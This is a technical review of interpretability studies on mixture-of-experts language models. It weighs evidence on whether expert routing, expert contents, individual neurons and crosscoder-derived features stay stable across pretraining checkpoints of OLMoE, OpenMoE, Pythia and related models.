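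The architectures also make the two percentages hard to compare. An OLMoE layer uses only an eighth of its neurons for each token, so 1% of the layer's neurons equals 8% of the number one token uses, compared with 1% in a dense layer. In addition, all the prompts for one relation share a template and end in the same words, so the router may send them to many of the same experts. Gains could then look concentrated simply because the test uses few experts.

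The layer profile is the strongest evidence for early settling. It lists the importance of each feed-forward layer at a given checkpoint, with 16 numbers for OLMoE and 32 for OLMo-7B. Wang and colleagues correlated the profiles from every pair of checkpoints, so slow drift would have lowered the average correlation. For OLMoE the average was 0.97, and it stayed at 0.97 when they extended the comparison to 1.2 million steps. The relative variation in the table is less informative because it divides the spread of a layer's importance over time by the size of its mean, and this ratio becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. A few such layers could account for much of OLMo-7B's 5.01.

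On this basis, the team concludes that OLMoE "locks into a stable importance profile" in fewer than 100,000 steps, or about 420 billion tokens and 8% of pretraining. This conclusion is about layers, whereas only about 13% of the neurons that were most important at 100,000 steps were still in the top set at 300,000 (0.4% would be expected by chance). Zhou and colleagues also found that neurons changed more than the totals for whole experts show.

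The masking experiments show that the scores find neurons that matter, since removing 1% of them lowers OLMoE's performance by over a third and OLMo-7B's by almost all. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to knowledge being spread more widely in OLMoE. Another possible reason is that OLMoE's expert layers add relatively little to the running vector. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *Output Dilution* that the output of these layers varied 74 times less from text to text than the output of the feed-forward layers in OLMo-2 1B, a smaller dense model. If the layers contribute less, masking their neurons should do less damage.

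A comparison of two models can't show that the division into experts caused any of this. OLMoE has half as many layers as OLMo-7B and uses less than a fifth as many parameters per token. It trained on twice as many tokens, and its data contained more code and mathematics, which the team acknowledges as a possible confound. Neither model has experts in its attention layers, yet OLMoE's were also much steadier, with a profile correlation of 0.97 against 0.49. Perhaps stable expert layers steady the rest of the network, but a difference in data, depth or training settings would explain both results more simply. A better comparison would be between K2-Horizon's 36-billion-parameter model and its dense counterpart.

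The evidence also skips the level between neurons and layers, because Wang and colleagues did not calculate how stable whole experts are. The case for using experts as reference points depends most on that measurement. Li and colleagues intervened on experts, but only in finished models. OLMoE's HIT@10 was between 0.15 and 0.19 with one active expert per layer and 0.81 with three, close to the complete model's 0.83. Blocking the ten most important experts lowered OLMoE's score on geographical questions by 76%, as measured by the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank. The same intervention lowered the score of Qwen 1.5-MoE, which also has shared experts, by 43%.

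These results support treating experts as functional units. They also suggest that the least important experts in a token's route can change without much effect, and that the order of the experts at the top matters more. However, in OLMoE the top choice settled later than the set of eight.

### Describing whole experts

To use an expert as a reference point, a researcher also needs some description of what the expert does. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether a one-sentence description is enough.

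They first studied the neurons inside the experts, training classifiers on six MoE models and six dense ones to detect 58 concepts, such as whether a token is a verb or part of a LaTeX fraction. Each classifier could use between one and 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, the network has probably not spread the concept over many. In the MoE models, classifiers often did nearly as well with one neuron as with 64. The dense models lagged furthest behind when classifiers could use only one. Results were better for MoE models that activate a smaller share of their experts. For example, they were better for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates a sixteenth of its experts, than for Mixtral, which activates a quarter.

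This comparison favours the MoE models, since Herbst and colleagues kept the best result for each concept over all layers and experts. OLMoE has about a million expert neurons to choose from, against 131,000 feed-forward neurons in OLMo-1B and 352,000 in OLMo-7B. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. This second point is hardly a flaw for following experts through training, because researchers would follow the router and expert together.

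Next, they labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of two larger models. For each expert, they searched two million tokens of text for the snippets where it contributed most, measured as the length of its output vector times its routing weight. A language model was given the top 20 snippets and the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model then received 20 new snippets, ten from the expert's own top examples and ten from those of other experts in the same layer, and judged which ones fitted the label.

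Most labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.8. A label vague enough to fit all 20 snippets would score 0.67, so 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. The labels also describe only the expert's strongest responses. Each label is based on 20 snippets, while an average OLMoE expert would have received about 250,000 of the two million tokens.

Many labels name a narrow operation instead of a broad subject. Expert 17 in OLMoE's layer 15 closes brackets in LaTeX, for example, and expert 57 in layer 1 continues fragments of chemical terms. Other experts handle whole domains, as expert 3 in layer 4 does with patents and legal documents.

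Herbst and colleagues tested whether the labels describe effects on the model's output. They picked 30 OLMoE experts at random from three layers and had a language model write 20 prompts for each expert, using only its label. Each prompt contains a trigger word, where the expert should activate, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They ranked the layer's experts by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score.

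In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight. Only eight experts are active, so a place in the top eight means only that the router selected it. On prompts written for other experts, the labelled expert was inactive 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an expert chosen at random. The labels therefore predict when an expert will be active much better than chance. They are less well tested as descriptions of what an expert contributes, because the experiment calculates each expert's contribution without removing any expert to see the effect.

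Expert 5 in OLMoE's layer 11 received a label about common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 snippets. The expert also completed words such as "jungle", as well as file paths and web addresses, and the label scored 0.46. If a researcher wrote such a label at an early checkpoint and it failed at a later one, the expert might not have changed, because the label was too narrow from the start.

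### Experts as small as features

An expert of OLMoE's size can do many things, so we learn a limited amount from knowing that a token went there. Developers could use very many tiny experts, so that choosing an expert comes close to choosing a feature. The routing record would then list the features the model found in each token.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) trains models of this kind. Each of the 19 layers has 768 experts with eight hidden units each, and the router selects 38 experts per token. Each expert reads the whole input vector but writes only one number, always to the same coordinate of the layer's 768-number output. In an ordinary MoE layer, every expert writes to all the coordinates.

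To measure how readable the coordinates are, a language model described each one from 20 passages in which it was highly active, then rated how well the description fitted 20 others. If $r$ is this rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and $q$ is the rating of a description borrowed from another coordinate, the specificity is

$$\frac{r-q}{1-q}$$

The average was 0.523 for the new design, 0.375 for a dense model and 0.268 for a standard MoE model with the same number and width of experts. The standard MoE model's descriptions fitted their own passages slightly better than the new design's did (0.630 against 0.601). But borrowed descriptions fitted almost as well, often because they gave little detail beyond the fact that the text was code.

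The fixed output positions therefore probably made the coordinates readable, since small experts alone did not. The tiny experts in the standard model may still have been readable, because the test examined coordinates, and a coordinate belongs to one expert only in the new design. The standard model also predicted text best, with a loss of 2.22 against 2.417 for the new design and 2.452 for the dense model, though it had a third more parameters than the new design.

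Mankash and colleagues also intervened on individual experts. After "A right angle is 90", their model predicts "degrees". They added the values of seven coordinates that were active on this prompt to the activations for "A rectangle has four". The most likely next word changed from "sides" to "degrees". None of 500 random sets of coordinates produced this change. They had chosen the example and the strength of the intervention after trying several.

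The fixed output position is useful for studying development because it removes one way an expert can change. Training can alter what activates the expert, but its output always goes to the same position. Later layers may still learn to use that position differently.

The team measured readability at only one checkpoint per architecture, so whether the labels last is unknown. They also didn't measure how early the routes settle. In one pair of runs, the new design had a higher loss than the dense model for about the first 5.5 billion of the 10 billion training tokens. They suggest that the router may have been slow to specialise but note that a loss curve can't establish this. If they are right, designs with tiny experts may provide reference points later in training than OLMoE does.

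### Predictions for early labels

If experts are good reference points, a label that fits an expert soon after lock-in should still fit it at the end of training. Herbst and colleagues' procedure could test this on OLMoE's public checkpoints. A researcher would write labels at an early checkpoint and score them, unchanged, at later ones. Swapping labels between experts in the same layer would show how much of the score comes from labels vague enough to fit other experts. Writing new labels at the end of training would show how much of any decline in score comes from changes in the experts and how much from the difficulty of labelling them at all.

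The labels would have to cover outputs as well as inputs. If the router still sends patents to expert 3 in layer 4, the label "processes patents" will remain accurate even if training has completely changed what the expert does with them. For a stricter test, researchers could write trigger and target words based on the early label and check whether the expert still promotes the targets at the end of training. Here too, they should count only tokens that reach the expert at both checkpoints.

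Reblitz-Richardson ran a limited test of a related idea at 11 OLMoE checkpoints between step 5,000 and step 1.2 million. The test used a separate classifier for each expert at each checkpoint to distinguish sentences with moral content from matched neutral sentences, based on the expert's output. If some experts specialised in moral content, the same ones should have done best each time. Instead, the five most accurate experts changed almost completely between checkpoints, with an average overlap of about 0.09. The paper gives a chance level of 0.08, although it should be about 0.045 for this measure.

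This result counts against a lasting "moral expert", but it is weak evidence about experts that do have a distinct role. In the finished model, all 64 experts in the best layer exceeded 84% accuracy, so their ranking by accuracy was mostly noise. The experiment also bypassed the router and ran every expert on the average of the sentence's vectors. Those vectors already contain the moral information, so even an expert with random weights would probably pass much of it on.

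The prediction is riskier for experts that stand out from the rest of their layer, such as the one that closes LaTeX brackets. If that expert already promotes closing brackets at step 5,000 and continues to do so until the end of training, its index identifies a function as well as a location. The index identifies only the location if the expert receives the same LaTeX tokens throughout but promotes something else at first.

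## The case that experts reorganize while routes hold

An expert's index may identify only a location. On this view, the router settles early and continues to send an expert much the same tokens, but training keeps changing which of the expert's neurons contribute most to its output.

The architecture allows experts to reorganize while routes hold. *Grouter* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a separate frozen network chooses the experts for every token before training begins, and the developers store its choices with the training data. The routes are stable from the first step, before the experts have learned anything, so stable routes alone can't prove that the contents of experts have settled.

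The main evidence that those contents keep changing in ordinary training comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tracked the neurons of OLMoE and OpenMoE through pretraining.

### Measuring the importance of a neuron

A neuron contributes $p\,a_i w_i$ to the output of its layer: the routing probability times its activation times its output vector. RAMP (routing-aware magnitude profiling), the importance score that Zhou and colleagues developed, measures the size of this contribution over a whole set of text. For neuron $i$ of expert $e$ and a set of text $D$, it is

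$$I_i^e(D)=\left(\sum_{t\in D}\left[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\right]^2\right)^{1/2}\lVert w_i^e\rVert$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of the text and $p^e(t)$ is zero whenever the router does not select the expert. Suppose an expert receives two tokens with routing probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. If a neuron's activations on them are 3 and 8, the products are 0.6 and 0.8, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 1. With an output vector of length 0.5, the neuron's score is 0.5.

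RAMP multiplies by the length of a neuron's output vector. If training doubled the neuron's activations and halved its output vector, the layer's computation and the score would therefore both stay the same. But the score rises when the expert receives more tokens. Unlike the Gated-LPI score in Wang and colleagues' study, RAMP needs no correct answer, so researchers can apply it to any text. However, it gives a neuron the same score whether the neuron makes the right word more or less likely.

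Zhou and colleagues used eleven sets of 128 documents covering chat, code, mathematics, medicine, Chinese, finance and law. They looked for patterns in half of the documents and checked them on the other half. For every layer, document set and pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they ranked the layer's neurons by importance at each checkpoint and correlated the two rankings. They then added up the neurons' scores within each expert, and ranked and correlated the experts in the same way. This produced 5,808 comparisons from 34 checkpoints of OLMoE and 264 from seven checkpoints of OpenMoE, which has only four MoE layers.

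### Neighbouring checkpoints

| Result on the second half of the documents | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation of expert rankings, neighbouring checkpoints | 0.990 | 0.916 |
| Median correlation of neuron rankings, neighbouring checkpoints | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| Comparisons in which the expert ranking was steadier | 5,775 of 5,808 | 201 of 264 |
| Average correlation of neuron rankings, first and last checkpoint | 0.337 | 0.450 |

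In OLMoE, the expert ranking was steadier than the neuron ranking in almost every comparison. The pattern was less consistent in OpenMoE, where the neuron ranking was steadier by at least 0.12 in a tenth of comparisons.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a similar difference between the two levels in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*. They trained two models from scratch: T5, which is dense, and Switch Transformer, an MoE model with 16 experts per MoE layer. They scored each neuron by how well its activation predicted a property of the input, such as which of two senses a word had or whether a factual statement was true. They then averaged the scores of an expert's neurons to score the expert. The ranking of experts reached a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints after about 15% of training, while the ranking of neurons didn't reach that level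 until about 75%.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that pretraining goes from coarse to fine, with the group of neurons that handles a function becoming stable before the roles of the neurons inside it. This is also the most natural reading of the OLMoE results if we compare only neighbouring checkpoints. Over all of OLMoE's pretraining, however, the coarse level (experts) changed nearly as much as the fine level (neurons), with correlations of 0.433 and 0.337 respectively.

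### Neuron changes under steady loads

Neurons could change rank just because the router starts sending their experts more or fewer tokens. To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues looked for comparisons in which the load shift was at most 5% but the correlation between the neuron rankings was below 0.90. Both conditions had to hold on the first half of the documents and also on each half of that subset. They found 240 such cases in OLMoE and 27 in OpenMoE.

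They then fixed the list and repeated the measurement on the other documents, because some extreme cases picked out of thousands will be extreme by luck, and those should fail a second test on new text. Of the 240 cases in OLMoE, 209 met both conditions again, as did 22 of the 27 in OpenMoE. When the second set of documents was also divided in two and cases had to pass in both parts, 197 remained in OLMoE and 20 in OpenMoE.

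This is good evidence that the order of the neurons can change substantially while the experts' loads stay almost constant, but it doesn't show that this is typical. The 240 cases are 4% of OLMoE's comparisons. More than a tenth of them had a neuron correlation below 0.90 on the second set of documents, so most of the larger changes in neurons are not among the 240. In many of the excluded cases the load probably shifted by more than 5%, although some may have missed a threshold on one of the smaller samples.

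### Changes within and between experts

A neuron's share of its layer's total importance can change in two ways. Its expert can become more or less important as a whole, or the neuron can gain or lose ground against others in the same expert. Zhou and colleagues separated the two. Let $m_e$ be the expert's share of the layer's importance and $q_{e,i}$ the neuron's share of its expert's importance. The neuron's share of the layer is $P_{e,i} = m_e q_{e,i}$, and its change between two checkpoints is exactly

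$$\Delta P_{e,i} = \underbrace{\Delta m_e\,\bar q_{e,i}}_{\text{between experts}} + \underbrace{\bar m_e\,\Delta q_{e,i}}_{\text{within the expert}}$$

where a bar stands for the average of the two checkpoints.

Take a layer with two experts, A and B, and two neurons in each. Between two checkpoints the neurons of expert A exchange their importance, and nothing else changes:

| Neuron | Share before | Share after | Change between experts | Change within the expert |
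|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |
| B1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Expert A has 0.6 of the layer's importance at both checkpoints, so $\Delta m_A$ and the between-expert part are both zero. Neuron A1 falls from two thirds of its expert's importance to one third, so its share of the layer's importance changes by $0.6 \times (-\tfrac{1}{3}) = -0.2$. Ranking the experts would show no change, but the correlation between the two neuron rankings is only 0.2.

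To summarise a whole layer, Zhou and colleagues added up the absolute values of each part and calculated what share of the total came from changes within experts. In the example, the entire total comes from these changes. If expert A's share had also fallen from 0.6 to 0.5 and expert B had gained the difference, the within-expert changes would total 0.37 and the between-expert changes 0.20, for a within-expert share of 0.65.

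Among the cases selected for steady loads, the real medians were 0.783 for OLMoE and 0.649 for OpenMoE. The within-expert part was larger in all 267 cases.

This unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because random changes could also produce it. Suppose that 1,024 equally important neurons each gained or lost a little importance at random. The sum of their absolute changes would be proportional to 1,024, but the change in the expert's total would be proportional only to the square root, 32, because most gains and losses would cancel. The within-expert share would then be about 0.97. Importance is spread unevenly in real experts, which lowers this baseline, but any change spread over many neurons should still give a share well above one half. Selecting cases with steady loads raises the share further. The measured values are low enough to suggest that neurons in the same expert often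 gained or lost importance together.

### A steady separation between subjects

The overlap between the neurons most important for different kinds of text hardly changed during OLMoE's pretraining. At each checkpoint, Zhou and colleagues took the most important 6.25% of the neurons in each layer (4,096 of 65,536) for each of nine kinds of text, then measured how many neurons two of these sets had in common. Two random sets of this size would share 6.25% of their neurons on average.

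After 20 billion tokens, sets from different documents of the same kind shared 70.5% of their neurons, and sets from different kinds of text shared 20.8%. The gap stayed between 48.1 and 49.7 percentage points for the rest of pretraining. In OpenMoE, the gap stayed between 29.9 and 35.2 points from 200 billion tokens on, though both overlaps declined.

Part of the overlap within a subject arises because documents on that subject use the same experts. To estimate this part, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed its actual number of neurons, but chosen at random. The measured overlap exceeded this figure by at least 29.7 points at every checkpoint, so documents on the same subject share particular neurons inside the experts as well as the experts themselves.

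After the first 0.4% of pretraining, the gap used to measure OLMoE's specialisation barely changed. The neuron rankings at the start and end of that later period had a correlation of only 0.337, a change that tracking the gap alone would miss. The paper's interpretation is that the degree of specialisation is fixed early, while the neurons that carry each subject keep changing.

The second half of this claim needs a more direct test. A rank correlation weights every neuron equally, and 94% of neurons are outside the top set for any one subject. Changes in their ranks could account for much of the low correlation even if the top neurons mostly kept their places. Comparing OLMoE's code neurons at 20 billion tokens with those at the end of training would show whether they did. Turnover among the top neurons is likely, since the most important neurons in Wang and colleagues' study changed considerably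 even between consecutive checkpoints.

### The same load from different tokens

The most serious weakness of the steady-load test is that experts can exchange tokens while their loads stay the same. Different neurons will then respond, and the ranking of neurons will change. Such a case would pass Zhou and colleagues' test even if none of the expert's weights had changed.

Changing only the volume of traffic does not change how an expert's neurons rank by score. They all share the same routing probability and selection decision, so doubling the amount of the same text multiplies all their scores by the same factor. The ranking can change only if training changes the mix of tokens, the vectors that represent those tokens or the expert's own weights, and only a change in the weights reorganises the expert itself.

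How much the mix of tokens changes depends on the interval between checkpoints. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) compares the experts selected for the same tokens at different checkpoints. With ordinary routing, in which each token goes to its highest-scoring experts, the selections agreed strongly between nearby checkpoints and less between the most distant ones. OLMoE's saturation figures fit this pattern. An exchange of tokens therefore explains the low correlation between the first and last checkpoints better than it explains the smaller changes between neighbouring ones. But Zhou and colleagues' checkpoints were about 150 billion tokens apart on average, so some exchange could have occurred even between neighbours.

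There is also evidence that OLMoE's routing keeps changing in an organised way. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) used ten evenly spaced checkpoints to study training documents on which the model's loss had already settled. For each document and layer, they listed the experts with the highest average routing weights, stopping once those weights made up 70% of the total. They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document's list into another's.

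This distance kept falling among documents on the same subject after the loss had settled. It fell most in the early layers and rose in the last one. The distance between mathematics and code documents showed no steady trend. The distances couldn't change if every document kept the same list, so some routing must have changed. However, the lists also depend on the order of the experts and on their exact weights, and both can change while every token keeps the same eight experts.

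The same study supports the idea that experts take longer to settle than routers. Li, Fan and Zhou recorded the overall size of the weights at successive checkpoints and measured how much its rate of change dropped between early and late training. The drop was 0.151 for the router, 0.083 for attention and 0.063 for the experts. The measure is crude because weights can change direction without changing size, and because a router that changes fast at first has further to slow down.

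A researcher could better test whether the experts themselves change by recalculating the neuron rankings using only tokens that reach the same expert at both checkpoints. Any remaining change would come from the incoming vectors or from the weights. To separate these, the researcher could save the vectors from the earlier checkpoint and run them through the later version of the expert. If the neurons still changed rank, training would have reorganised the expert itself.

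### Averaging over a thousand neurons

Another objection is that the expert ranking might look steadier than the neuron ranking even if experts are not especially stable. An expert's score is a sum over 1,024 neurons, and random fluctuations partly cancel in a sum.

Cancellation alone is not enough to produce this result. If we added up neurons picked at random from the layer, the noise would shrink relative to the total, but so would the real differences between groups, and the correlation would stay about where it was. Sums become steadier when the neurons in a group have something lasting in common. Even a weak common factor is enough. Suppose that 1% of the variation between neurons comes from a factor shared by all the neurons of an expert, and the other 99% is individual. In sums of 1,024 neurons, the shared factor accounts for

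$$\frac{1024 \times 0.01}{1024 \times 0.01 + 0.99} \approx 0.91$$

of the variation. An obvious candidate for this factor is traffic, since all the neurons in an expert process the same tokens with the same routing probabilities. A correlation of 0.990 between expert rankings may then tell us little more than that the experts' traffic was steady.

To control for group size, Zhang and colleagues assigned neurons to random groups as large as the experts. The ranking of these groups settled more slowly than that of the real experts, so something other than size must make experts stable. In Switch Transformer, the reason could be that all the neurons in an expert process the same tokens. But T5 has no router, and every neuron in it processes every token, yet its groups also settled before its neurons did. The neurons in each T5 group must therefore have had related functions. This relatedness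 was partly by construction, because the groups came from an analysis of the finished model, but the T5 result is still the best evidence that the coarse-to-fine pattern isn't just an effect of routing. Repeating the random-group control on OLMoE would need no new training.

The neuron changes might also be noise. Zhou and colleagues partly address this by checking, in the steady-load cases, whether a neuron that gained importance on the first set of documents also gained on the second. Chance agreement would be around 50%. In OLMoE, the direction agreed for 71% of all the neurons that changed and for 89% of the 1% with the largest changes. The figures for OpenMoE were 66% and 76%. At least in OLMoE, the larger changes are clearly not an accident of the team's choice of documents.

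They could still result from when the checkpoints happened to be saved. Both sets of documents went through the same two versions of the model, so if a neuron's weights fluctuate from step to step, the same fluctuation will appear in both. The correlation between the first and last checkpoints is more informative. If neurons only fluctuated around a fixed ranking, distant checkpoints would resemble each other about as much as neighbouring ones do. A fall from 0.939 to 0.337 means much of the change lasted.

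We can also ask how far the changes between neighbours should have added up. As a rough guide, if the changes in each of OLMoE's 33 intervals were independent, the correlations would multiply. The average neighbouring correlations were 0.933 for neurons and 0.985 for experts, which gives

$$0.933^{33} \approx 0.10 \qquad\qquad 0.985^{33} \approx 0.6$$

The actual figures were 0.337 and 0.433. The neuron ranking changed less over the whole run than its short-term movements would suggest, so some of those movements must have been reversed. The expert ranking changed more than its short-term movements would suggest, which suggests that experts tended to keep rising or falling in the same direction. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints therefore exaggerates the difference between the two levels, because it makes neurons look less stable than they are in the long run and experts look more stable.

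### Importance and function

RAMP measures how much a neuron contributes but not what it contributes. If training turned a neuron's output vector towards entirely different words without changing the vector's length, the neuron's score would stay the same. Conversely, a neuron can move up the ranking because its expert now receives more medical text, even though the neuron does the same thing as before. The rankings may therefore understate or overstate the change in what neurons do.

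Zhou and colleagues used finished models to test whether a neuron's score reflects more than how many tokens its expert receives. They divided each neuron's score by the square root of that number and selected the top neurons again. In OLMoE, the gap between same-subject and cross-subject overlap fell from 50.7 to 37.7 points. About a quarter of the separation between subjects therefore depended on how often experts were used, and the rest on how strongly neurons responded to the tokens they received.

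In another test, they counted only the eight kinds of token that appeared in every set of text. The gap was again about three quarters of its original size. So even for the same common tokens, the most important neurons depend on the surrounding text. This matters when describing an expert by listing the tokens routed to it, because the list may stay the same while the contexts, and with them the active neurons, change.

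They also removed neurons to test whether the model needed them. Removing the 10% most important for code lowered the finished OLMoE's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 37.2% to zero. Removing the 10% with the lowest importance across subjects left it at 34.2%. Removing a random 10% lowered the score by at most 15.9 points on any task in any of the six models in the study. These results show that high importance scores identify neurons the model depends on.

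Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks from the subject whose neurons they had removed, so their results don't establish that the code neurons are specific to code. Some of these neurons may be necessary for writing any coherent text, in which case removing them would have ruined scores in other subjects too.

### Stable layers and changing neurons

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that OLMoE's importance profile is stable within 100,000 steps seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, but it concerns whole layers, not experts or neurons:

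| Level in OLMoE | Source | Checkpoints compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Wang and colleagues | all pairs, steps 10,000 to 600,000 | correlation 0.97 |
| 64 experts per layer | Zhou and colleagues | neighbours, about 36,000 steps apart | rank correlation 0.990 |
| 65,536 neurons per layer | Zhou and colleagues | neighbours, about 36,000 steps apart | rank correlation 0.939 |
| 65,536 neurons per layer | Zhou and colleagues | steps 5,000 and 1,200,000 | rank correlation 0.337 |
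| Top 1% of neurons | Wang and colleagues | consecutive, at 70,000 steps | overlap 27% |
| Top 1% of neurons | Wang and colleagues | consecutive, at 200,000 steps | overlap 17% |
| Top 1% of neurons | Wang and colleagues | consecutive, at 1.2 million steps | overlap 44% |

Every token passes through every layer, so the stability of the layer profile is not directly connected to routing. The profile could also stay stable however much the layers reorganised internally, just as expert A in the example kept its total while its neurons changed places.

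The two studies' neuron-level results agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. A rank correlation of 0.94 still allows considerable turnover among the top-ranked neurons. If scores are normally distributed, about two thirds of the top 1% would still be in the top 1% at the next checkpoint, which is an overlap of about 50% by Wang and colleagues' measure. They found 44% at the end of pretraining, with checkpoints further apart and a different importance score. Their overlaps from earlier in training were lower, which suggests more turnover than a correlation of 0.94 implies, at least among the neurons that help OLMoE recall 906 facts.

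Zhou and colleagues' medians pool all of pretraining, so they don't show when the neurons changed most. But Wang and colleagues found that the overlap rose steadily after 200,000 steps, and Zhang and colleagues found that neurons took about three quarters of training to settle. A lower learning rate may explain some of this late stability. Still, if the pattern holds for OLMoE's experts in general, a researcher could identify an expert's important neurons late in pretraining and expect many of them to still be important at the next checkpoint. That would be much less safe to assume at 200,000 steps, even though most of the routes in the later layers had settled long before then.

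## The case for tracking features directly

The third position is that researchers should track features, wherever in the model they lie, rather than routes or neurons. This may be the better choice if neurons can swap roles inside an expert while its routes stay the same. A feature may draw on many neurons in several experts, and it can survive a change in which neurons produce it. On this view, researchers comparing two checkpoints should ask whether the model represents place names at both, how strongly, and to what effect. Whether the router sends "Wales" to expert 43 at both matters little, and stable routing is at most a convenient way to sort the data.

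Since features have no index, researchers have to find them first and then match them across checkpoints.

### How a crosscoder works

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is on a token, and most activations are zero. Its decoder adds up the directions of the active features to reconstruct the vector. But training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint produces separate dictionaries, so feature 512 in one has no connection with feature 512 in the next.

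A crosscoder learns a single list of features for several checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses a four-step crosscoder method to study how language models learn grammar.

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint. For each token, this gives one activation vector $x_c$ per checkpoint $c$.
2. Multiply each vector by an encoder matrix specific to its checkpoint, add up the results and set negative values to zero:
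$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^c\, x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$
Each feature $i$ now has one activation $f_i$ for the token, which all the checkpoints share.
3. Reconstruct each checkpoint's vector with its own decoder, $\hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^c f + b_{\text{dec}}^c$. Column $i$ of this decoder, $W_{\text{dec},i}^c$, is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$.
4. Adjust all the matrices to reduce the loss
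$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^c \rVert$$

The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises each feature at each checkpoint by its activation times the length of its decoder vector, with strength $\lambda$. If the model has not yet learned a feature at an early checkpoint, the feature's decoder vector for that checkpoint adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks the vector towards zero.

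The lengths of the decoder vectors therefore indicate when a feature is present. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{2} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{1} \rVert + \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{2} \rVert}$$

A feature with a norm of 0.2 at the early checkpoint and 1.8 at the late one scores $1.8/2.0 = 0.9$, so it belongs mainly to the later checkpoint. A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong at both, but its direction may have changed, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length also score 0.5. Researchers have to compare the vectors themselves to find out whether a feature has rotated.

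### Grammar features in three dense models

Bayazit and colleagues studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints around which the models' accuracy or activations changed markedly. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, using middle-layer activations from about 400 million tokens.

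The task was subject–verb agreement. After "The octopi", for example, a model should find "have" more likely than "has". The effect of a feature is how far the log-probabilities shift towards the wrong verb when its activation is set to zero. Bayazit and colleagues estimated this effect from gradients for all features at once, then calculated what share of a feature's total effect fell at each checkpoint. They call this share the relative indirect effect. These are some of the features they found in Pythia:

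| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and word endings tended to become less important, while features for grammatical categories became more important. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then levelled off, but new features kept becoming important afterwards. In BLOOM, several early features worked for only one language, while later ones more often worked for several.

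To check the gradient estimates, the team removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time, in Pythia and OLMo. They took the ratio of the real effects at two checkpoints and correlated it with each of the two scores. The average rank correlation was about 0.95 for the relative indirect effect, against 0.79 (Pythia) and 0.84 (OLMo) for the relative decoder norm. The length of a decoder vector is a fair guide to when a feature matters for a task, but measuring the feature's effect is better.

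The shares are less exact than they look. Bayazit and colleagues set effects below 0.1 to zero, so a feature with an effect of 0.09 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.30 at the later one would get a share of 1.00 at the later checkpoint instead of 0.77. The shares also use absolute values, which hides whether a feature switched from helping to hurting. The dictionary also captures the mature model less well. Replacing the real activations with the triplet crosscoder's reconstructions raised Pythia's loss by 0.03 at the 1-billion-token checkpoint but by 0.54 at the last one.

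### An early turning point

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed training in more detail, using crosscoders trained on 32 checkpoints each of two dense models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features that weren't already present in the random starting weights began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Around that step, most features also turned sharply, to directions nearly perpendicular to their old ones, and then rotated more slowly.

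Once formed, most features were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so these features lasted almost as long as they could have. Some formed abruptly and others gradually, so phase transitions can't explain all of them. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a repeated sequence, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

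Step 1,000 corresponds to about 2 billion training tokens in Pythia. If OLMoE has a similar turning point after a similar amount of text, that point comes well before OLMoE's first public checkpoint.

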